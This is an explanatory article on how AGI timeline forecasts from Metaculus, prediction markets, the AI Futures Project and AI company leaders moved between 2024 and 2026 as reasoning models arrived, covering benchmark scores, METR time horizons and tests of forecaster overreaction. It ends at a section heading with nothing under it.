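# How reasoning models moved AI timeline forecasts, 2024 to 2026

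## What a timeline forecast is and what reasoning models changed

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though nearly every forecaster defines it slightly differently. Between late 2024 and late 2026, published timelines moved earlier, then later, then earlier again. Many people attributed the first two shifts to reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first of them, o1, in September 2024.

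A careful forecast is a probability distribution. It assigns some chance to arrival in 2027, some to 2028, and so on, with some left over for "after 2050" and "never". Headlines give one number, usually the mode (the single most likely year) or the median (the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival).

For AI these tend to differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive before today but could take decades longer than expected, so the probabilities rise to an early peak and then decline slowly. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 holds the following (invented) view.

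| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 16% | 22% |
| 2028 | 13% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 73% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 88% |
| Later or never | 12% | |

The mode is 2027. The running total first passes 50% in 2030, so the median is 2030. If a newspaper quotes 2027 one year and 2030 the next, its readers will think the forecast has moved back three years, even though the forecaster has not changed it.

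*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers that had compared its old modal year with a newer figure of a different kind. The newer figure was the output of the group's forecasting model with every input at its median value, which can differ noticeably from the median of many simulated runs. The inputs were Eli Lifland's, but the newspapers presented the result as the view of his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. The group admitted that it had never reported its old medians very prominently. Part of the reported delay was real, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months.

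The choice of milestone can shift a date as much as the choice of statistic. The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, the earliest of which is full automation of coding. It first called this the Superhuman Coder and later replaced it with the slightly weaker Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. The project's working definition of AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2025 Lifland's median was 2030 for the coder and 2031 for AGI.

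A gap of one year makes sense only if automated coders greatly speed up the remaining research. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that covers AI risk, questioned this in January 2026 because most staff at AI companies are not software engineers, so even if coding were free and instant, something else might limit the pace of research. Someone who accepts that argument could agree with Lifland about coding and still put AGI years later. Definitions also change within one person's record of forecasts. Lifland's median was 2041 in 2020, for a forecasting site's question about "weakly general AI", and about 2060 in 2021, for "transformative AI". The change of question must account for at least some of that roughly nineteen-year difference.

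### How a reasoning model works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Until 2024, most of their progress came from pretraining with more data and more computation. By late 2024, people in the field were reporting slower returns from this, and in February 2025 Kokotajlo referred to "the pretraining slowdown" as a known event that had shaped his intuitions. Reasoning models mattered to forecasters partly because they gave developers something else to scale up.

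The additional training uses reinforcement learning (RL). Developers take a pretrained model and a set of problems with answers that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out its working, which is called its chain of thought. A checker marks each final answer right or wrong. Training then makes the kind of working that led to right answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. As 80,000 Hours points out, the model may have reasoned for hundreds of pages, and the mark doesn't show which passage made the difference.

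The finished model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers a question. OpenAI has published few details, but the Alignment Forum post *o1 a technical primer* infers that OpenAI used the simplest method available, with no separate search program, and that the model tries out alternatives within its own chain of thought. The post describes the result as removing "one of the last hard barriers to AGI".

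OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted the two sources of these gains separately. On AIME, a competition for strong American high school mathematicians, o1's accuracy rose steadily with more RL during training, and also as the trained model spent longer thinking about each question. Both charts used logarithmic scales for computation, so each further step up in accuracy required multiplying the amount of computation.

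The AIME scores show the effect of the second source alone. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without this training, solved 12% of the 2024 problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, an increase that reflects both better training and longer thinking. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 attempts. The model was the same in all three cases, so these last two gains came from more computation per question, which the field calls inference scaling.

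A company pays for RL once per model, but it pays for thinking time every time someone asks a question. How long the improvement could continue therefore depends partly on how much of it came from each. Toby Ord later addressed this question when he argued that the gains would slow. Forecasters were also unsure how broad the gains would be, because this kind of RL needs checkable answers. In early 2025 nobody knew whether skill gained on mathematics and code would carry over to work that a computer cannot grade.

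### The o3 scores

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on September 12, 2024, and announced its successor, o3, on December 20. Two of o3's results stood out.

The first result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of small colored grids. The solver sees a few examples of a transformation, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid, which takes a person about 30 seconds. The benchmark dates from 2019, and five years of increasingly large pretrained models had made little progress on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December version of o3 scored 76% under a limit on computation and 88% without one. The second result was 25.2% on FrontierMath, a collection of problems that typically take a specialist several hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* called that score unprecedented.

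Both scores had caveats that got too little attention at the time. OpenAI told ARC Prize that o3's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and the run cost about $4,500 per puzzle, according to 80,000 Hours. The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 53% at its medium setting and failed to return most of its answers at the high setting. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath's development, which became widely known only on the day of the announcement. In June 2026 the benchmark's maintainer corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, so the 25.2% is not strictly comparable with later scores.

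The best models now score close to the maximum on both benchmarks. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the top models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 as of November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the corrected FrontierMath.

The meaning of the ARC scores is still debatable. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats o1 and o3 as a turning point, since models without the extra reasoning step still did poorly on the first set of puzzles in March 2026. But the foundation also believes that later models had, deliberately or not, trained on a dense sample of similar puzzles. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the benchmark's number code for colors in its reasoning even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Partly to avoid this problem, the foundation built a third benchmark of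 unfamiliar interactive games. The best models scored below 1% on it in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks are a poor basis for extrapolation when models go from failing them to solving them within two years. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which graded tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a scale with no ceiling in principle.

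They gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from about a second to around 30 hours. One of the shortest is to say which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out the rules for converting data between two formats from examples and write a program that applies them. They timed professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timing. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times.

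For each model the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

*P*(success) = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here *t* is the human time for the task and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each model has its own fitted values of *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Since the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, those figures imply a success rate of about 20% on tasks of just under four hours.

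The 50% horizons of leading models released from 2019 to early 2025 doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249). The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the trend, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, though Kwa and colleagues warned that this period was too short to support a forecast. Going from 59 minutes to one working month (167 hours) takes a little over seven doublings. Counting from early 2025, horizons would reach that length around mid-2029 at the slower rate and in spring 2027 at the faster one. Much of the later disagreement among forecasters was about which trend to extend. By early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024.

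A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours, or that it can do anything a person does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer with no background on the project. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models did worse on the messier ones. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasters still rely on the measure. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

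### The three moves

Timelines first shortened between late 2024 and early 2025. After o1 and o3, company leaders spoke of AGI within a few years, and at the start of 2025 forecasters on the platform Metaculus expected it in July 2031. Lifland moved his median from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 that December, though he credited an early version of his group's model and better scores than he had expected on a test of AI research engineering. Kokotajlo, whose median had been 2027 since late 2022, moved his later, to 2028, in February 2025.

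Forecast dates moved later in the second half of 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, the main disappointment was that the gains were narrow, since models that had become much better at mathematics and code still could not reliably book a flight. Doubts about the cost of further scaling added to the disappointment. By January 2026 the Metaculus date had slipped to November 2033, and Lifland's median had returned to 2035. Measured capability kept improving during this period. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the best available model had been improving about twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

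The third move began within weeks. On the same day in early February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, both much better than earlier models at long programming tasks. 80,000 Hours updated its explanation of the 2025 slowdown to report that experts were shortening their timelines again. 80,000 Hours knew of no single new technique behind the change, and its best guess was that many small improvements in training data, RL and the software around the models had compounded until the tools became useful enough for ordinary work.

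## Metaculus and the prediction markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events and build a scored track record. Its best-known AI question is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" About 1,900 people have answered it, and the July 2031 and November 2033 dates mentioned above, reported by 80,000 Hours, are medians of their answers. The question has its own definition of general AI, which affects how far reasoning models could move the date, though journalists often cite the result simply as the crowd's date for AGI.

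### What the question requires

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, runs a copy of the question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces the criteria in full. A single AI system must be able to do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favor the human participants and expose the machine.
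- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. The system must work autonomously from human-readable instructions, with suitable robotic hardware.
- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a question-and-answer test covering many academic subjects, and score at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only one answer per problem.

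The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to report its progress while it builds the car. This rules out a bundle of specialized programs. The Turing test and the car each require only one good demonstration.

The question can resolve in any of three ways: a demonstration that meets every criterion, a credible statement by the developers that their system could meet them, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. The official answer is the date someone first described the system publicly, even if the judgement comes later.

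80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the definition as both too strict and too loose. A system that could do any remote job would fail if it couldn't handle the car. But a system could pass without being able to work on long projects or come up with new scientific ideas, so it might not be able to automate AI research. Metaculus forecasters also seem to think that passing would fall well short of transforming the world. A Metaculus list that gave August 2033 for general AI showed a median of February 2044 for "transformative AI", though only 164 people had answered the latter question.

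Metaculus also asks about "weakly general AI", which involves no robotics. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes two of the four tests. The system must solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The other two tests are a less demanding Turing test and a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Here too, a single system must pass every test and be able to explain itself.

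Each forecaster enters a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus averages the latest distribution from each person and displays the median of that average. Newer forecasts count for more, with weight proportional to *e*^√*n*, where *n* is a forecast's place in the order from oldest to newest. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so carry about half the total weight. A small number of active users can therefore move the date considerably, and they may be different people from one year to the next.

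### How the date moved

The Decoder's article reported a median of October 2031 for general AI, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. The article discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist nonprofit, reposted the article on July 18, 2023. The October 2031 median must therefore date from between March and July 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released o1.

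More readings are available for the period after o3. The Metaculus list with the August 2033 date features *AI 2027* as a topic, so it dates from April 2025 or later. It is probably older than a copy that the reference site Longterm Wiki saved on March 20, 2026, because it shows fewer comments on the question. The latest reading comes from Metaculus itself, sometime between late July and late October 2026.

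| Date of reading | Median for general AI | Median for weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | October 2042 |
| March–July 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | |
| Early 2025 | Around mid-2030 | |
| Between April 2025 and March 2026 | August 2033 | November 2027 |
| About January 2026 | November 2033 | |
| March 20, 2026 | August 2032 | April 2028 |
| July–October 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |

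Nearly all of the shortening happened before reasoning models existed. The median moved about 26 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which The Decoder attributed mainly to progress in language models. Between mid-2023 and the start of 2025, which includes the release of o1 and the announcement of o3, the median moved three months.

That comparison may understate the effect of o3, which OpenAI had announced less than two weeks before the new year. Many forecasters would not have updated yet, and the reading of around mid-2030 suggests that some soon did. But even if reasoning models caused the whole difference between October 2031 and mid-2030, they brought the date forward by only about 15 months. In a chart from 80,000 Hours, the crowd's average estimate falls from 50 years away to five within four years. That change is real, but o1 and o3 did not cause most of it.

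The crowd reacted more strongly to the disappointments of 2025. Its median moved 28 months later over the year, and 80,000 Hours found that the date to which forecasters gave a 25% chance also moved later, from 2027 to 2029. In 2026 the median moved three years earlier, to November 2030, which is eight months earlier than it was at the start of 2025.

The weakly general question doesn't fit this account very well. Between the undated list and the March 2026 copy, its median moved five months later while the median for general AI moved a year earlier. A single change of opinion about AI progress would normally shift both dates in the same direction. Different people answer the two questions and update at different times, which may explain some of the mismatch. The crowd's 2023 median for the weakly general question, January 2026, was also clearly too early, as that month passed with the question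 still open.

### How robotics can hold the date back

The question resolves only when a system meets every criterion, so the chance of it resolving by a given date can't be higher than the chance of a system meeting the hardest criterion by then.

A forecaster might give a 45% chance that a robot can assemble the car by the end of 2031, and a 70% chance that AI meets the other criteria by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 32%. If a new reasoning model made the forecaster certain that AI would meet the other criteria by then, the combined chance would rise to 45%. That is still below half, so the median would stay after 2031. Further progress in mathematics or coding would not change that unless it also helped with robots.

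Reasoning models had little room to raise the exam score, because GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, already averaged 88.7% on MMLU. There was much more room on the programming test, APPS, where researchers had reached only 22% with the original GPT-4. But by early 2025 developers had not published APPS scores for most of their best models, so it was hard to tell how close those models were to passing.

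Other forecasts suggest that the robotics condition does affect the forecast date. When Manifold users opened a market on the Turing test alone, Metaculus's median date for an AI passing such a test was July 2028, according to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* That is earlier than any of the dates for general AI in the table.

Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive. In the latest reading, the median answer was 28 months. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. It would be strange for superintelligence to come first unless something like the model car requirement were delaying the general AI date. The calculation is only suggestive, because adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence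 question.

The robotics condition may not determine the forecast date, because forecasters may believe that better reasoning will speed up robotics research, or that AI able to automate research would soon solve the remaining problems. The gap between the two Metaculus questions shrank from 69 months in 2023 to 38 months in the latest reading, partly because the general AI date moved earlier, but more because weakly general AI has taken longer than the crowd had expected.

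### Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough probability. For AGI, these prices are a weak check on Metaculus, even though traders lose money when they are wrong.

Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question displays an average date. In Manifold's figures, that date was early 2036 in April 2025 and had moved about four months later by April 2026. An average is later than a median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates, so 2036 doesn't contradict the Metaculus dates. The average's stability isn't very informative, because the page showed the same total of about 12,000 units of play money in both years, which suggests that hardly anyone traded in between.

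Another group of Manifold markets used a looser definition of AGI, AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In early 2025 they put the chance of AGI at 14% before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. These odds implied a median arrival date in 2028, about two years earlier than the Metaculus date from around the same time. The Manifold definition has no robotics condition, which probably explains some of the difference.

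Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade with real money, have mostly offered contracts about what OpenAI does or says. In early 2025, traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 24% on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket. OpenAI made no such announcement. A company could declare AGI early as marketing, or avoid the word for contractual reasons, so these prices were partly forecasts of corporate behavior. According to TechBullion, a business news site, Kalshi traders in January 2026 gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, while Polymarket traders gave AGI by 2027 a 9% chance. The 2025 and 2026 contracts cover different events, so comparing their prices doesn't show whether traders became more or less optimistic.

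### Did the crowd change its mind too much?

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something, and anyone who never did between 2024 and 2026 would have ignored a lot of evidence. Pushing a forecast back two years and then bringing it forward three would be a problem only if the changes were larger than the evidence justified, even though it looks unreliable.

In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, the AI forecasting company FutureSearch compared published forecasts from 2023 to April 2026 and found that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The author also felt able to predict the direction of the next revision. A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to do that, because anyone who expects to move a forecast earlier next month already has a reason to move it earlier today.

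The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this principle into a test. Take an event that will either happen or not, and let *p*₀ be today's probability and *p*₁ tomorrow's. If the forecaster is rational, the average value of *p*₁, as seen from today, is *p*₀. Writing E for that average, the expected squared change is

E[(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²] = E[*p*₁²] − *p*₀²

The forecaster's uncertainty can be measured by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Its expected fall is

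*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − E[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] = E[*p*₁²] − *p*₀²

The two right-hand sides are the same at every step, so we can add up the steps. Over any period, the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*). For a rational forecaster who starts at 50%, the squared changes should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. An average well above 0.25 over many forecasts is a sign of overreaction.

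The Metaculus example uses the event "general AI arrives by July 2031". Its probability was 50% at the start of 2025, because July 2031 was then the median forecast date. The other probabilities below are invented but are roughly what the later medians would imply.

| Reading | Chance of arrival by July 2031 | *p*(1 − *p*) | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 50% | 0.250 | |
| About January 2026 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.0144 |
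| March 2026 | 44% | 0.246 | 0.0036 |
| July–October 2026 | 54% | 0.248 | 0.0100 |

The squared changes add up to 0.028, while uncertainty fell by only 0.002. These two quantities need to match only on average, across many forecasts. In a single forecast, the squared changes exceed the fall in uncertainty whenever the probability moves back towards 50%, which sometimes happens even when the forecaster is rational. Here it happened twice, in March and later in 2026, which is about as surprising as getting heads twice in a row.

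The total movement was also modest. A forecaster at 50% in January 2025 should expect 0.25 of squared movement by July 2031. Spread evenly over six and a half years, that is about 0.038 a year, or a typical annual change of about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the 12-point fall during 2025. The squared movement from all three changes was less than half of what an even spread would predict for the period. This comparison is rough, since more frequent readings would pick up more movement and the most informative news may come close to the deadline.

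The crowd's own forecast is also uncertain enough that forecasters should expect to move the date by a couple of years fairly often. In early 2025, the middle half of the distribution ran from December 2026 to March 2039, a little over 12 years. In the latest reading, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036, about eight and a half years. A two-year shift in the median is about a sixth of the earlier range and just under a quarter of the later one.

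Some of the delay in 2025 would have happened without any bad news. Suppose the crowd began the year with a 5% chance of general AI arriving during 2025 and about 6% for each year around the median. When the year passed without general AI, the crowd had to rescale the remaining 95% to 100%. The new median would be the date by which the old distribution had reached 52.5%, about five months later than before, which could explain up to five of the 28 months.

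The test assumes a single forecaster who remembers everything, but Metaculus combines forecasts from a changing group of users and gives most of the weight to recent ones. If pessimists were more active in late 2025 and optimists in 2026, the median would swing even if nobody had changed their mind. A clear failure of the test would therefore not show that the individual forecasters were irrational.

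The movement between 2022 and 2023 is harder to defend. Suppose the crowd's probability of general AI by October 2031 rose from 15% to 50% in that year (the 15% is a guess). Rational forecasters who start at 15% should reach 50% at most 30% of the time, because the event should happen in half of the cases where they do. A jump of that size would be unusual but wouldn't prove a mistake, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out within a few months of each other. The stronger evidence against the crowd is that its forecast had been moving in the same direction for years. Its median was about 50 years away in 2020 and had already moved more than a decade earlier before the large jump. By FutureSearch's argument, forecasters who noticed that trend in 2022 should have moved their dates earlier then.

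## Company leaders and researchers after o3

The Metaculus date barely moved when OpenAI announced o3, but the heads of the three leading AI companies began to sound much more confident. In January 2025 all three said that AGI, or something close to it, would probably arrive within about five years. Only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind clearly gave an earlier date than he had shortly before o1.

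### Altman, Hassabis and Amodei

On January 5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *Reflections* that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI" and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. The post gave no date for AGI, but he told Bloomberg around the same time that it would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Two weeks later, he told excited fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Fortune, 2025).

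Altman's milestones kept changing, so it is hard to say how far his date had moved. In May 2023 he and two colleagues wrote that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In September 2024, less than two weeks after o1 came out, he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030. By January 2025 he was saying "probably" instead of "conceivable", but he was also playing down the importance of AGI. Time quoted him calling it "a very sloppy term" and predicting that it would matter much less than people thought.

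OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system that can generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. OpenAI did not expect its first profit until 2029, so Altman can't have had that definition in mind.

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025), an interview published on January 23, Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI was "probably three to five years away", meaning 2028 to 2030. He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. In August 2024, a month before o1, he had said only that he wouldn't be surprised to see AGI within the next decade.

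His earlier range already included 2028 to 2030. In May 2023 he told a conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", according to Fortune (2023). He also didn't credit o3 for the newer forecast. He listed reasoning, planning and long-term memory among the abilities that models still lacked, and doubted that any current system could have invented the game of Go or worked out relativity from what Einstein knew.

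Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, became more confident without bringing his date forward. At Davos that January, he was "relatively confident" that models would gradually become better than people at almost everything within two or three years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*. He wasn't sure it would happen as early as 2027, and told the Wall Street Journal that it could plausibly take longer, Windows Central reported.

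Longport's *Claude founder* quotes Amodei as saying he had been considerably less certain until three to six months earlier. That period includes the release of o1, but Amodei did not describe reasoning models as a breakthrough. He thought reasoning emerged from training models with reinforcement learning and was not a totally new method.

Amodei had also said "two or three years" on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2023, but for a weaker milestone, a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour of conversation. His stronger milestone comes from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It describes "powerful AI", which he also called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

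Weights & Biases' *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions* reports that in January 2025 Dario Amodei expected such capabilities within two to three years. In a statement Anthropic published around the Paris AI summit in February, he wrote that they would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

Anthropic turned this into an official forecast in March, though its wording varied. When it announced its recommendations to the White House, the company said it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" and attributed the date to Amodei's essay. Amodei had written in the essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In the submission, dated March 6, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also stated without qualification that powerful AI would be built during the Trump administration. Someone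 who read only the announcement would think Anthropic's central expectation was a date that Amodei had presented as the early end of a wide range.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast before o1

Three months before o1 was released, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already published a date as early as Anthropic's. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He used AGI to mean models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

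He based his forecast on counting tenfold increases in computation. He expected better hardware, bigger budgets and more efficient training to add about five more by the end of 2027, equivalent to 100,000 times as much computation. That was roughly the gap between GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, and GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high school student. He argued that another jump of the same size from GPT-4 would reach expert level.

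He then added gains from what he called "unhobbling", or removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. One of these limits was thinking time. He estimated that the models of early 2024 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (fragments of words) on a problem, like a person thinking for a few minutes. Using millions would be more like working for months.

Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore assumed that something like a reasoning model would work. When o1 and o3 appeared, people who had doubted that assumption had good reason to change their forecasts, but those who had accepted his argument had little reason to. Reports of a pretraining slowdown in late 2024 cast doubt on the largest part of his calculation around the time that o1 supported a smaller part.

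### Why the gains might continue

In *The case for AGI by 2030* (March 2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made probably the best public case for expecting further gains. He argued that progress had four drivers, all with room to grow: pretraining, reinforcement learning (which developers had only recently begun to scale up), longer thinking when a model is used, and agent scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it work through a task in many steps.

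These drivers can reinforce one another. A better base model produces more successful attempts for reinforcement learning to build on, and more reliable reasoning makes agents much more useful. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete the task about 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete it about 82% of the time.

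Todd expected all four drivers to continue until 2028 and perhaps until 2032. After that, the supply of money, electricity, chips and researchers would probably limit them. So by around 2030, either AI would be good enough to speed up AI research or progress would slow. He thought, based on benchmark trends, that AI might complete projects of several weeks by 2028. He also thought the company leaders were probably too optimistic. When readers pressed him, he agreed that the biggest limit on models at the time was their ability to act as agents.

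Researchers on the forum LessWrong debated how much reinforcement learning and longer thinking could improve models. Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) concluded that o1 and o3 had left timelines "largely unchanged", or perhaps a year shorter. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that Kidd had overlooked the main use of such a model, which was to produce training data for the next one.

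In Gwern's account, a model makes many long attempts at a hard problem until one reaches the right answer. Developers remove the dead ends from that attempt and train the next model on the cleaned-up version. The new model finds the answer quickly, so the same amount of thinking lets it tackle harder problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at board games in a similar way, by training on the results of its own searches.

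If this works, the cost of long thinking matters much less, because a company can pay heavily for it once, while making the next model, and then sell a cheap model that no longer needs to think for so long. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, calls this process iterated distillation and warns that it may shorten timelines. Iterated distillation could also leave outsiders less informed, since a company may keep its best model for training and never release it.

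Another commenter asked where the feedback would come from. In Go, the rules determine the winner, but no comparable rules exist for judging a book summary or a mathematical proof written in English. The commenter suspected that OpenAI relied on questions and answers written by people, in which case training would stall on problems too hard for people to answer.

The worry was reasonable at the time, because models often reached correct answers through bad arguments. When experts graded full proofs for problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, none of the leading models tested scored above 5%.

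Gwern was doubtful too, expecting the o1 approach to plateau in areas where answers can't be reliably checked. He wrote that being very good at coding "doesn't automatically make you a genius at, say, booking plane tickets". A year later, 80,000 Hours used almost the same example to explain why forecasts had moved back. But Gwern also thought that mastering only mathematics and coding would be "massive for AI progress", which is a reason to expect short timelines even if the gains stay narrow.

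### Incentives and receding dates

Company leaders have an interest in short timelines, which help them raise money and recruit. In the same week as Amodei's Davos interview, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. Critics compared AI leaders to Elon Musk, who predicted almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year.

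The incentive is a good reason to think the dates are too early, but a weaker explanation of why a date changed, because the leaders had the same incentive in 2023. It also should have affected what they told investors, yet OpenAI expected revenue of only about $100 billion in 2029, well under half of Microsoft's at the time. That seems low for a company that expects to have built AGI by then. Todd replied that revenue would lag behind capability, and that investors might not have believed a higher figure. His second point isn't very convincing, since it assumes OpenAI was candid about AGI but not about its revenue.

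If the comparison with Musk is fair, the predicted distance should stay the same as the years pass.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Milestone | Stated distance or date | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | August 2023 | Passes for an educated person for an hour | 2–3 years | 2025–2026 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Better than humans at almost everything | 2–3 years | 2027–2028 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | 1–2 years | 2027–2028 |
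| Hassabis | May 2023 | AGI | A few years to a decade | By 2033 |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | AGI | 3–5 years | 2028–2030 |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029–2030 |

Amodei's first two statements fit the objection, although the second milestone is much harder than the first, and Patel thought by 2026 that the 2023 forecast had been basically accurate. Amodei's later statements don't fit it. In January 2026 he expected his "country of geniuses" within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), so the time remaining in his forecast had shrunk by a year over the previous year. Fortune (2026) reported nearly the same forecast, that AI would be as capable as all humans within two years.

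Hassabis has also mostly kept to his date. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he still expected AGI around 2030 and now considered 2029 possible, because progress in agents had made him more confident in the industry's technical path. Unlike the other reports, heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he told Kantrowitz in a later interview that AGI was five to ten years away.

Anthropic's official date is harder to defend, since the forecast Amodei made in January 2026 allows for arrival as late as the start of 2028. When Patel interviewed him again that year, Amodei said that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", a margin that covers most of the two or three years he forecasts ahead.

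### Greenblatt's test of the early-2027 prediction

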